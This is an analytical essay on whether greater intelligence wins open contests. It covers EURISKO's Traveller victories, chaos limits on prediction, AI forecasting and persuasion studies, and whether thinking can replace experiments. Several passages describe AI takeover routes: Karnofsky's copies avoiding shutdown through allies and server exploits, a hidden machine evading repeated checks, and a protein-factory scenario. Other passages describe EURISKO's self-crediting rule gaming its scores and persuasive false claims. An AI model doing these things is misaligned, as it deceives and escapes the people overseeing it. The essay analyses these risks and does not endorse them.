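The table also assumes that each side recognises the best option when it sees it. In practice, a side has to choose the option that looks best, and a long search turns up options that look good only because the side has misjudged them.

Suppose that the true values of the options and the errors in judging them are independent, and that both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 estimates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. Since half of the variance in the estimates comes from error, the chosen option is worth half its estimate on average, or 2.29. Decision analysts call this overestimate the *optimiser's curse*. It arises even when the estimates are unbiased, because choosing the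 highest estimate tends to select a favourable error.

If errors are *e* times as large as the true spread, the option chosen from a thousand is worth 3.24 / √(1 + e²) on average. With errors three times the true spread, it is worth 1.02, less than the 1.54 an opponent would get by judging only ten options perfectly. With errors equal to the true spread, it is worth 2.29. Removing those errors raises the value to 3.24, while keeping them and searching a million options raises it to 3.44, so better judgement can help nearly as much as searching a thousand times as many options.

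Errors can also have a heavy tail. If they do, and the true values follow a bell curve, the option that looks best in a large enough search will almost always be the one the searcher has overestimated most.

A side that knows about the curse can correct for it by lowering its less reliable estimates. Suppose a familiar move is reliably estimated to be worth 2, while a strange one is estimated to be worth 3, but errors in the estimates of strange moves vary as much as the moves' true values. Halving the second estimate to account for this gives 1.5, so the familiar move is the better choice. A very capable side that cannot test its new ideas may therefore have good reason to fight conventionally. Moves that only the smarter side understands give it an advantage if it can also judge their value accurately.

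### EURISKO and the Traveller tournaments

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, is a famous case of a program finding options that people had missed. In 1981 and 1982 it helped him win tournaments of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame that is part of Traveller. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fight.

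Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the design of the fleets decided most battles and tactics hardly mattered. More than a hundred pages of rules governed the designs. A ship had about 50 features, each with roughly ten possible settings, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships. Ten settings for each of 50 features would give 10⁵⁰ versions of a single ship, though the rules made many of them illegal. The game's designers had analysed the game with a mathematical model and concluded that about 20 enormous ships made the best fleet. Most entrants brought similar fleets, with one huge gun on each ship, light armour and fairly high agility.

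*Note to Self* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog, lists all 96 ships in Lenat's fleet. The main force was 75 slow, heavily armoured ships of 11,100 tons each, built from hollowed asteroids because those were cheap. They relied on many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Lenat's ships and 5 of the enemy's, which left him with 81 against 15. After three more exchanges, he had 46 and the enemy had one. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing.

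Several of the program's designs exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit. When a lifeboat happened to survive a simulated battle, the program also found that a tiny, very agile ship was practically impossible to hit. The opponent in the final surrendered after Lenat pointed out that if he began to lose, he could leave such a ship in front, repair the others behind it, and restart the battle as often as he liked.

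To reach these designs, Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a reasonable fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, at first at random, and simulated battles between the resulting fleets. It then compared winners with losers to form rules of thumb, such as that more ships were better, which guided later changes. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of battles at about 10,000. That many battles could test only a tiny fraction of the possible fleets, so the program depended on choosing well which ones to test.

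Its simulation also used the tournament's own rules, so a fleet that did well in the simulation was likely to do well in the tournament. A general has no equally accurate simulation in which to test a new idea before a war.

Where EURISKO's scoring was less reliable, its search exploited the flaws. According to Johnson, Lenat noticed that the program kept raising its rating of one new rule of thumb. The rule did nothing useful except find the most highly rated concepts and enter its own name as their creator. A person checking the results could catch this, and Lenat reviewed them about every 12 hours of running time, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked.

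For the 1982 tournament, the organisers changed the rules to remove most of the features EURISKO had exploited. They banned repairs, for example, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only about a week in advance, too late to start from scratch. But some general rules of thumb still worked, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs. Most ships in the new fleet were very fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the previous year's fleet, and Lenat won again.

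Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The case is therefore evidence about a person working with a search program, and most of that evidence comes from Lenat himself. Johnson's account relies heavily on what Lenat told him. After Lenat died in 2023, a programmer found his old files in a public archive, and White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user has since run the program with almost no changes. This confirms that EURISKO was a working program, but does not show how much of the winning fleet came from it.

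*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by someone who ran tournament play, confirms that "Rocks" with missiles had beaten the sleek warships people expected to win. Housman also complained about unhittable ships, and about designers who fitted a single battery of many weapons to exploit the damage rules. He wrote of designers in the plural, so other players may have found some of the same tricks. Lenat reported that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet. Lenat's win did not make him undisputed national champion, since *Note to Self* lists two other national tournaments that year, with different winners and no play-off.

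*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, suggests that the victories reveal more about the game than about EURISKO. Anyone who simulated enough battles on a computer might have found a winning fleet. If so, the victories are still evidence that searching helps when the set of options is large and neglected, but weaker evidence that winning required an unusually intelligent program.

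Few people had explored the fleet rules, and most players designed by analogy with real navies. Lenat thought this neglect was important. EURISKO found much less in elementary mathematics, where it devised no powerful new rules of thumb specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat attributed this to the many great minds that had already worked on those subjects. The comparison fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a better searcher gains most where people understand least, but it rests on one program and its creator's judgement of the results.

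The tournament was nevertheless a closed contest. Every entrant had the same rulebooks, and Lenat broke none of the rules. He gained because the action space was large and others had examined little of it. His wider dispute with the organisers was open, and they had a stronger move. They told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

### Surprising moves from less capable systems

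Even processes with no understanding can surprise experts. In digital evolution, a computer makes random changes to a population of designs or simulated creatures, keeps those that score best and repeats this many times. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers whose evolving programs exposed unknown bugs, produced unexpected adaptations and met the stated goal in ways the researchers had not intended.

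The collection is good evidence that this happens, since its contributors witnessed the events and their stories were fact-checked before publication. But we can't infer much from it about how often this happens, because people contribute stories about surprising runs and not about the many that produced nothing interesting.

Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI can be seen as cases of a program searching where people find it hard to search, though the program may be less competent than people overall. EURISKO fits this description. It knew nothing about the world outside its concepts, and Lenat thought its lack of common sense helped because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

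The bell-curve model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a strong searcher examines 1,000 conventional options, and the best one it finds is worth 3.24 on average. A weak searcher examines only ten, but in a neglected area where values vary twice as much, and its best option averages 3.08. If values there varied two and a half times as much, the weak searcher's best option would average 3.85, more than the strong searcher's. A side can therefore benefit from a large set of options by looking in a different place as well as by searching better. To benefit reliably, the smarter side also has to search the neglected areas, or at least notice what its opponent finds there.

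### Winning with familiar moves

A superior side may also win without finding anything new. When DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone, it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Experts can follow most of its moves. It controls the centre, protects its king and restricts its opponent's options, as good human players do, but more accurately and consistently.

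Small advantages in accuracy add up over many decisions. Suppose both sides choose from the same ten options at each decision, and one judges them perfectly while the other makes errors as large as the true spread in their values. The first side averages 1.54 per decision and the second 1.09, a difference of 0.45. With noise of 2, the more accurate side does better on a single decision only 59% of the time. Over 40 decisions, the gap grows 40-fold, but the noise grows only about 6.3-fold (√40) because independent accidents partly cancel. The more accurate side then wins 92% of the time, even though both sides knew the same moves.

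This is a reason to doubt that superhuman play depends on secret tricks, but Matt Clancy, replying to a similar argument, suggested that chess is too constrained to leave room for radically new ideas. Go has a much larger space of strategies. If the Go program AlphaGo Zero found more strategies that people had missed or struggle to understand, Clancy thought this would suggest that superintelligence becomes more powerful as the space of possibilities grows.

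Outside games, a side can also win by numbers. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if they worked together against it. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. There would be more than a hundred times as many copies as people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

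In the terms used here, this is a case about the materially stronger side, not the smarter one. The copies would have to avoid being switched off, which Karnofsky thinks they could do by recruiting human allies, buying property or exploiting security holes in the companies' servers. Many of these actions are illegal, but people already know about all of them, so the argument doesn't need unknown moves. It depends on the copies cooperating with one another, which Karnofsky assumes in order to ask what would follow.

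Many copies of one system could also widen the search for new moves, but by less than the same number of independent thinkers would, because the copies tend to have the same ideas. Suppose a million copies each propose one plan, and the plans' values follow a bell curve. If the plans were independent, the best would average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between any two plans is 0.9, the best averages only 4.86 × √(1 − 0.9), or 1.54, about the same as the best of ten independent plans.

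## Why more options can make the result harder to predict

A side gains little from finding a promising plan if it can't foresee the results. Each new option, whether for one side, its opponent or a bystander, adds to what a planner has to foresee. If ten governments, firms and armies each choose among five courses of action every month, there are nearly ten million possible combinations in the first month alone.

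A large number of combinations doesn't by itself make a result unpredictable. The air molecules in a tyre can take up an enormous number of arrangements, but the pressure stays almost constant because the differences between arrangements average out. In a war, the differences between combinations may not average out, because one misread order can change what everyone does afterwards.

### Planning years ahead

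Barak and Edelman argue that this sensitivity to small events limits how far ahead extra intelligence improves prediction. Beyond some horizon, they say, even the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.

They therefore expect AI to have its largest lead in work that people can check when it is finished, such as designing a bridge, and a much smaller lead in setting a country's strategy for a decade. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen for reasons that can be understood only by searching an enormous tree of moves and replies. They doubt that such plans would work in the real world.

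One reader objected that a machine needs only one long plan that works. Another pointed out that scientists also plan far ahead. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. A plan can therefore take many years without depending on anything chaotic. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, likewise suggests considering both how chaotic a system is and how far ahead someone is planning.

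The humans in Barak and Edelman's comparison also have AI tools, and people can often check an answer they could not have found, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics although it took many generations to discover. Chess is a discouraging precedent, however. Teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything.

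### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman argue that strategy rewards intelligence less than technical work does. As evidence, they cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
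| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. Firms seem unlikely to be overlooking cleverer candidates, given how much they pay.

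Other explanations fit the figures too. AI Impacts suggests there may be a trade-off between intelligence and other useful qualities such as charisma. Even without a trade-off, choosing people for many qualities at once lowers the average on each. If success as a leader depended equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence, people in the top 0.1% overall would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though more intelligence would always help.

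Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.85. On the simplest version of the argument they should fall, because running a larger firm presumably means dealing with more people and longer plans. And the data cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what would happen if one side were as far above every chief executive as a chess engine is above an amateur.

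### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some limits apply to any intelligence. Greater intelligence can fail to improve much on human performance because people already do a task almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because the task is too hard for anyone to do well. They find tasks that hard in *chaotic* systems, where small uncertainties grow exponentially. For example, weather simulations that run more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than guesses based on a place's historical climate.

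AI Impacts shows how quickly this can happen with a simplified game of pinball. The ball moves without friction among three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from its neighbours. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it meets the curved disc at a slightly different angle. An error of d in position changes that angle by at least d/R, and the reflection doubles the change. By the time the ball has travelled a distance L to the next disc, the error has grown to at least

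new error = (2L/R) × d = 5d

After N bounces, the error in the ball's position is 5ᴺ times its original size. If the error starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. After another bounce or two, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

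Better equipment helps only a little. With an initial error of a tenth of a millimetre, a player can predict the ball's path for only three or four bounces. Making the launch a million times more precise adds only eight or nine bounces, and quantum mechanics limits how precise the launch can be.

In some chaotic systems, people can still predict averages, such as how often the ball hits each disc. Heninger and Johnson warn that in others even the averages change unpredictably. They think the human brain may be chaotic in ways that affect behaviour, though they say the extent is unknown. If so, even a superintelligence could not predict exactly what a person will do by simulating him. This is a strong objection to plans in which one remark to a guard sets off a long chain of events ending in a secret weapons factory, but a much weaker objection to a plan to offer the guard money and see what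 he does.

### Correcting errors along the way

Professional pinball players avoid the three discs, where chaos makes the ball's path too hard to plan. As AI Impacts explains, they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They can get a high score without using the chaotic part of the table. Similarly, an army that can't forecast the weather for one day in June can choose an attack that works in rain or sunshine.

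A planner can also correct errors as they arise. *Open-loop control* means fixing every action in advance, while *feedback control* means repeatedly checking the situation and adjusting. Someone who tries to balance a metre-long stick on his palm with his eyes closed, moving his hand on a fixed schedule, is using open-loop control. The stick's lean roughly doubles every fifth of a second, so a lean of a tenth of a degree will bring it down in about two seconds. Starting a thousand times closer to upright would give him less than two more seconds. If he opens his eyes and moves his hand whenever the stick leans, he can keep it up for minutes. He can then predict that the stick will be upright a minute from now, even though he can't predict where his hand will be.

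Feedback works only if he notices the lean and moves before it becomes too large to correct. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather. People can partly control it by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. A plan that has to run for months without news or new orders is open-loop, no matter how clever its author was.

The weaker side can use feedback too. A guard who checks the locks every hour can undo a plan that a much cleverer prisoner began a month ago. The weaker side may also be able to move the contest into areas that nobody can predict. In the yardstick, if the gap is 1 and the weaker side raises the noise from 1 to 3, the smarter side's chance of winning drops from 84% to 63%.

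AI Impacts concludes that chaos makes a superintelligence's advantage smaller than people might expect, but not close to zero. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. Chaos also doesn't rule out all long plans, since people live in the same chaotic world and have landed on the moon. The amount a smarter side could gain depends on how many regularities people have yet to discover, which chaos theory doesn't show.

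### One clash or many rounds

Accidents matter less when a contest has many rounds, as in the earlier example of 40 decisions. With *n* independent rounds, the lead grows *n*-fold and the noise only √n-fold, so if the side with the better total wins, the yardstick becomes

chance that the smarter side wins = Φ(√n × gap / noise)

A long contest therefore favours the better side, while a single decisive clash preserves the influence of luck. The middle column of this table shows the effect when the gap in each round is a quarter of the noise:

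| Rounds | Independent rounds | Rounds with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 67% |
| 16 | 84% | 74% |
| 64 | 98% | 77% |

In real conflicts, the same piece of luck often affects many rounds. An army that has misjudged its enemy's numbers will have the wrong number in every battle, and one whose codes the enemy has broken will be at a disadvantage until it changes them. In the right-hand column, the luck in any two rounds has a correlation of 0.1. With that correlation, the smarter side's chance of winning never rises above 79%, however many rounds there are.

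Rounds also depend on each other when the winner of one carries an advantage into the next. If the side that wins the first battle captures the only port, that battle may largely decide a war of twenty battles. Chaos has a similar effect, because a small early accident can shape everything that follows. Feedback reduces this dependence. A side that repairs the damage from each accident before the next round makes the rounds more nearly independent, and so benefits more from having many of them.

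The formula doesn't apply if one failure ends the contest. A machine that has to hide from its makers, for example, may need to escape detection at every check. If it has a 95% chance of passing each one, it has only a 36% chance of passing twenty in a row. Each added check makes the machine more likely to be caught, so extra rounds help only a side that can lose some of them and still win.

### Forecasting against trained people

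In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that performance on many tasks has a ceiling and that trained people are already close to it. In the passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at one such task, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for another, persuading people to act against their own interests.

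Events in 2026 have cast doubt on the forecasting prediction. In February, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, still put people ahead of AI but projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The professionals won its spring tournament, which compared them with 173 bots on 297 questions about events from January to May. A review called *AI forecasting in 2026* found that teams of professionals had beaten teams of bots in every comparison up to then.

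By July, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI systems had caught up with *superforecasters*, the people with the best forecasting records, on the institute's own questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus forecasters had earlier given a bot a 15% chance of winning that Cup.

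A Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner usually needs luck as well as skill. An AI from the startup Preseen came third in the spring, but Astral Codex Ten reported that it had dropped to 40th partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Even so, he thinks AI is now close to matching skilled people, though a year earlier he doubted it could compete with them.

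He attributes its advantage mainly to speed and volume. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A fast system can also make a lot of money without better judgement on any single question. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems had arrived.

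The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. That judgment is premature for forecasting. The results show that AI forecasts as well as the best individuals, and perhaps slightly better, but not clearly better than well-equipped teams. The results would look like this for a while whether AI was about to stop improving at the human level or go far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be clear within two years.

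Chaos may set a final limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast, but most people are certainly not near it, and skill can extend the range. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, which differ from the ones in most forecasting tournaments. A general wants to know what will happen if he attacks in the north, not just whether the war will end by June. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, although it had matched them on ordinary ones.

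### Persuasion against expert humans

Narayanan has also said, in a podcast from the digital-rights group EFF, that he doesn't believe in a "magic piece of text" that could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. Barak and Edelman are similarly sceptical about manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can help.

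*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and several groups of humans could persuade 6,923 people, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

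The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The top performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
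| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters returned for the coaching and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

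The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its average reply was 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

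The AI gained this large advantage by making familiar moves faster, and there is no sign that it found a secret argument that works on everyone. The result also shows why chaos in the brain offers limited protection against persuasion. The AI didn't have to predict each person's exact reply, because it could read the reply and respond to it, and its approach needed to work only on average.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

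These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that expert humans are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. They don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction, since changing one's opinion of a policy requires no sacrifice and giving a few pence to charity requires very little. They also don't settle Barak and Edelman's case for humans with AI tools, because the debaters could use AI to practise but not during the conversations.

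The setting also helped the AI. It talked with strangers who had agreed to take part for pay, and the policy discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes. In an open contest, people can stop replying, ask a friend, or refuse to discuss anything important by text. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

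## What stands between a new idea and an action that works

Any new action has to get through five stages: someone must conceive it, judge it, obtain the means, carry it out and survive the opponent's reply. Suppose an army outside a walled city thinks of tunnelling under the wall. Somebody has to judge whether the ground will hold. The commander has to find miners and timber, and the miners have to dig in the right direction without flooding the tunnel. If the defenders hear them, they may dig their own tunnel and break into the attackers' one.

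### Where intelligence helps

Intelligence helps most with conceiving and judging an action, which require little besides information and time to think. Even the cleverest engineer can't deduce from his tent whether there is water under the wall. But he may think of a test that others missed, such as looking at where the trees grow.

To obtain the means, a side needs other people's property and labor. A good planner can find a method that needs less of both or talk someone into helping, but the timber still has to arrive, and the miners can refuse to go down. Once they are digging, being smarter helps the army notice mistakes early, but the pace depends on how fast people can dig. It also helps the army prepare for the defenders' reply, since a planner who expects a counter-tunnel can dig a decoy. That reply is also an action with five stages, which include suspecting a tunnel, working out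 where it is, finding diggers and reaching it in time.

Suppose, for illustration, that an action that reaches any of the five stages has an 80% chance of getting through it. Its chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A side that never failed at two of them, conceiving and judging, would still succeed only 0.8³ of the time, or 51%. And if the plan needs the consent of people who agree 30% of the time, it can't succeed more often than that, however well everything else goes. A smarter side may foresee the refusal and choose a plan that needs nobody's consent, so it can use its intelligence to improve its odds even at stages it doesn't directly control.

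Multiplying the chances of each step in this way can make almost anything look unlikely. Twenty steps with a 90% chance of success each give a 12% chance overall, yet people often finish twenty-step projects because they repair the steps that go wrong and work around the ones they can't repair. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The 33% is therefore best read as the chance that one fixed plan works with no second try.

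### Trying again

If each attempt has a 33% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 86% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.67⁵). An open contest offers many different things to try, so if failures carry no penalty, a side that keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually.

Failures often do cost something. The opponent may notice the attempt and arrest the plotters, or the attempt may use up the money. Suppose that each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign. If W is the chance of ever succeeding, then

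W = 0.328 + 0.672 × 0.5 × W

because the side either succeeds now, or fails, survives and is back where it started. Solving for W gives 0.328/0.664, or 49%, even with unlimited attempts. The table gives the same calculation for other costs of failure, and for a side with a 95% chance at each stage:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Eventual success at 80% per stage | Eventual success at 95% per stage |
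|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 49% | 87% |
| 100% | 33% | 77% |

In the top row, either side can make up for any lack of skill at any stage by persisting. In the bottom row, the long list of options doesn't help, because nobody gets to the second one. So Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that openness makes the smarter side's victory more certain holds only if a side can easily try again after failing, or if the smarter side rarely fails at any stage. If failure leaves little chance to try again and some stages depend on other people, the result stays in doubt.

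Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. Suppose all five plans rest on one belief about the enemy, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every plan fails, and if it is right, each has a 66% chance of succeeding. A single attempt still succeeds 33% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds falls from 86% to 50%.

Drug design is a real example. In June 2025 the startup Chai Discovery reported on an AI system that designs antibodies, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. About 16% of its designs worked in the laboratory. If each design had an independent 16% chance of working, twenty tries would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Chai tried up to twenty designs on each of 52 targets and found a working one for only half of them. Some targets were evidently hard for the system, and more designs of the same kind might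 not have helped much.

Tests can also reveal a plan before the main attempt, and each one adds to the risk. A secret plan that needs few tests is therefore much more dangerous than one that needs many, which is partly why people argue over how much testing a superintelligence would need.

### The protein-folding dispute

That argument often involves proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most functions in living cells. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. In a scenario Yudkowsky has described for years, a superintelligence emails genetic sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble into a microscopic factory. Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold.

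Yudkowsky had argued that a superintelligence could pick out special proteins whose folding was easy to predict. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program far short of superintelligence, exceeded that modest claim. In a blind competition with over a hundred other groups, it routinely predicted the positions of a protein's atoms with near-atomic precision. This is a good reason to distrust arguments that a problem must be too hard for any mind because the physics is complicated, since there may be a shortcut that nobody has found.

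*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* disputes what kind of problem AlphaFold solved. Over billions of years, evolution kept only a tiny, very regular set of possible proteins that fold reliably. AlphaFold learned that set from existing data, including well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment since the 1970s. So the program saved people a great deal of testing partly by learning from earlier experiments.

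Contrary to the same critique, a program specialised in proteins produced by evolution is not bound to fail on others. The general problem is very hard in its worst cases, but a designer can avoid those and look for new proteins that are easy to predict, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008.

AlphaFold's predictions also leave out a protein's surroundings and the other molecules attached to it. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger and colleagues compared the parts of the predictions that the program rated most reliable with experimental data for 102 crystal structures. Many matched remarkably closely, but some differed even where the program's confidence was very high. They concluded that the predictions speed up experiments but don't replace them. According to Berkeley Lab, researchers who want to know how a drug will dock with a protein still need experimental data.

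Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He has written that AlphaFold 2 doesn't let anyone specify a chemical function and get back a protein that performs it in a living system, and that this is why general-purpose biological nanotechnology doesn't exist yet. Both sides therefore agree that building a working machine takes more than predicting a structure, but they disagree about how much of the remaining work someone could do by thinking.

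### How far thinking can replace tests

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins by conceding that fast thinking doesn't speed up everything. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 1.2 hours, making it only two and a half times as fast overall.

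The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project is nine-tenths thinking and one-tenth waiting for tests. A mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast will finish it only about ten times as fast, because the waiting remains. If that mind also cuts the waiting by 90%, it will finish about a hundred times as fast as the original. At these speeds, almost any further time saved must come from running fewer tests or faster ones.

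Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways to do that. A better thinker may notice that old observations already contain the answer. It may replace one slow test with many quick, unreliable ones: if nine tests are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. Or it may list its ten best guesses and build a device that works if any one of them is true. They compare software engineers, who can test cheaply and so release things half-finished, with the builders of space probes, who can't and so think much harder before launch.

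Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using better methods. This is good evidence that people who work on a bottleneck can widen it. But the project still took thirteen years, including the work of inventing and proving those methods.

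They also cite Einstein, whose theory of gravity was first tested on new data after eight years, during the eclipse of 1919, although careful thinkers could tell from Mercury's orbit alone that it was right. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how much the sun should bend starlight and got half the correct figure. He corrected the error in 1915, while completing the theory, by reasoning and without any measurement of the bending. But anyone who had acted on his best reasoning in 1911 would have been wrong by a factor of two.

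*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the same supplement, applies the argument to microscopic machines. Designing them looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge" to Yudkowsky and Soares, and they think testing needn't take very long. They call this a guess, and say their case that humanity would lose doesn't depend on it.

The best argument against the guess is that a design might need few tests once its components have been measured. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already measured how every chip on it behaves. Nobody has a comparable catalogue for molecular machines, so whoever wants to build them has to start by measuring components. If later designs then needed few tests, most of the delay would come at the start.

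Few people have tried to estimate how long that start would take for any particular technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI will become but very little about how hard specific inventions are. It proposes choosing one technology, fixing assumptions about the number and speed of the AI workers, and estimating the time from those assumptions. People have sometimes judged feasibility well in advance. In 1903, 41 years before the first rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder rockets couldn't.

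### Cheap checks and slow checks

How much a better searcher gains also depends on how quickly it finds out whether an idea works. In mathematics and software, ideas can be tested quickly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a form of digital evolution in which language models, instead of chance, propose the changes to a program. DeepMind gave it more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It also made an important piece of the code that trains Google's AI models run 23% faster.

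AlphaEvolve could do this because a computer scored every attempt without waiting for a person. Not all work in either field can be scored this way. A proof written in ordinary prose needs expert readers unless someone translates it into a language a computer can check. A program can pass all its tests and still be useless to its customers.

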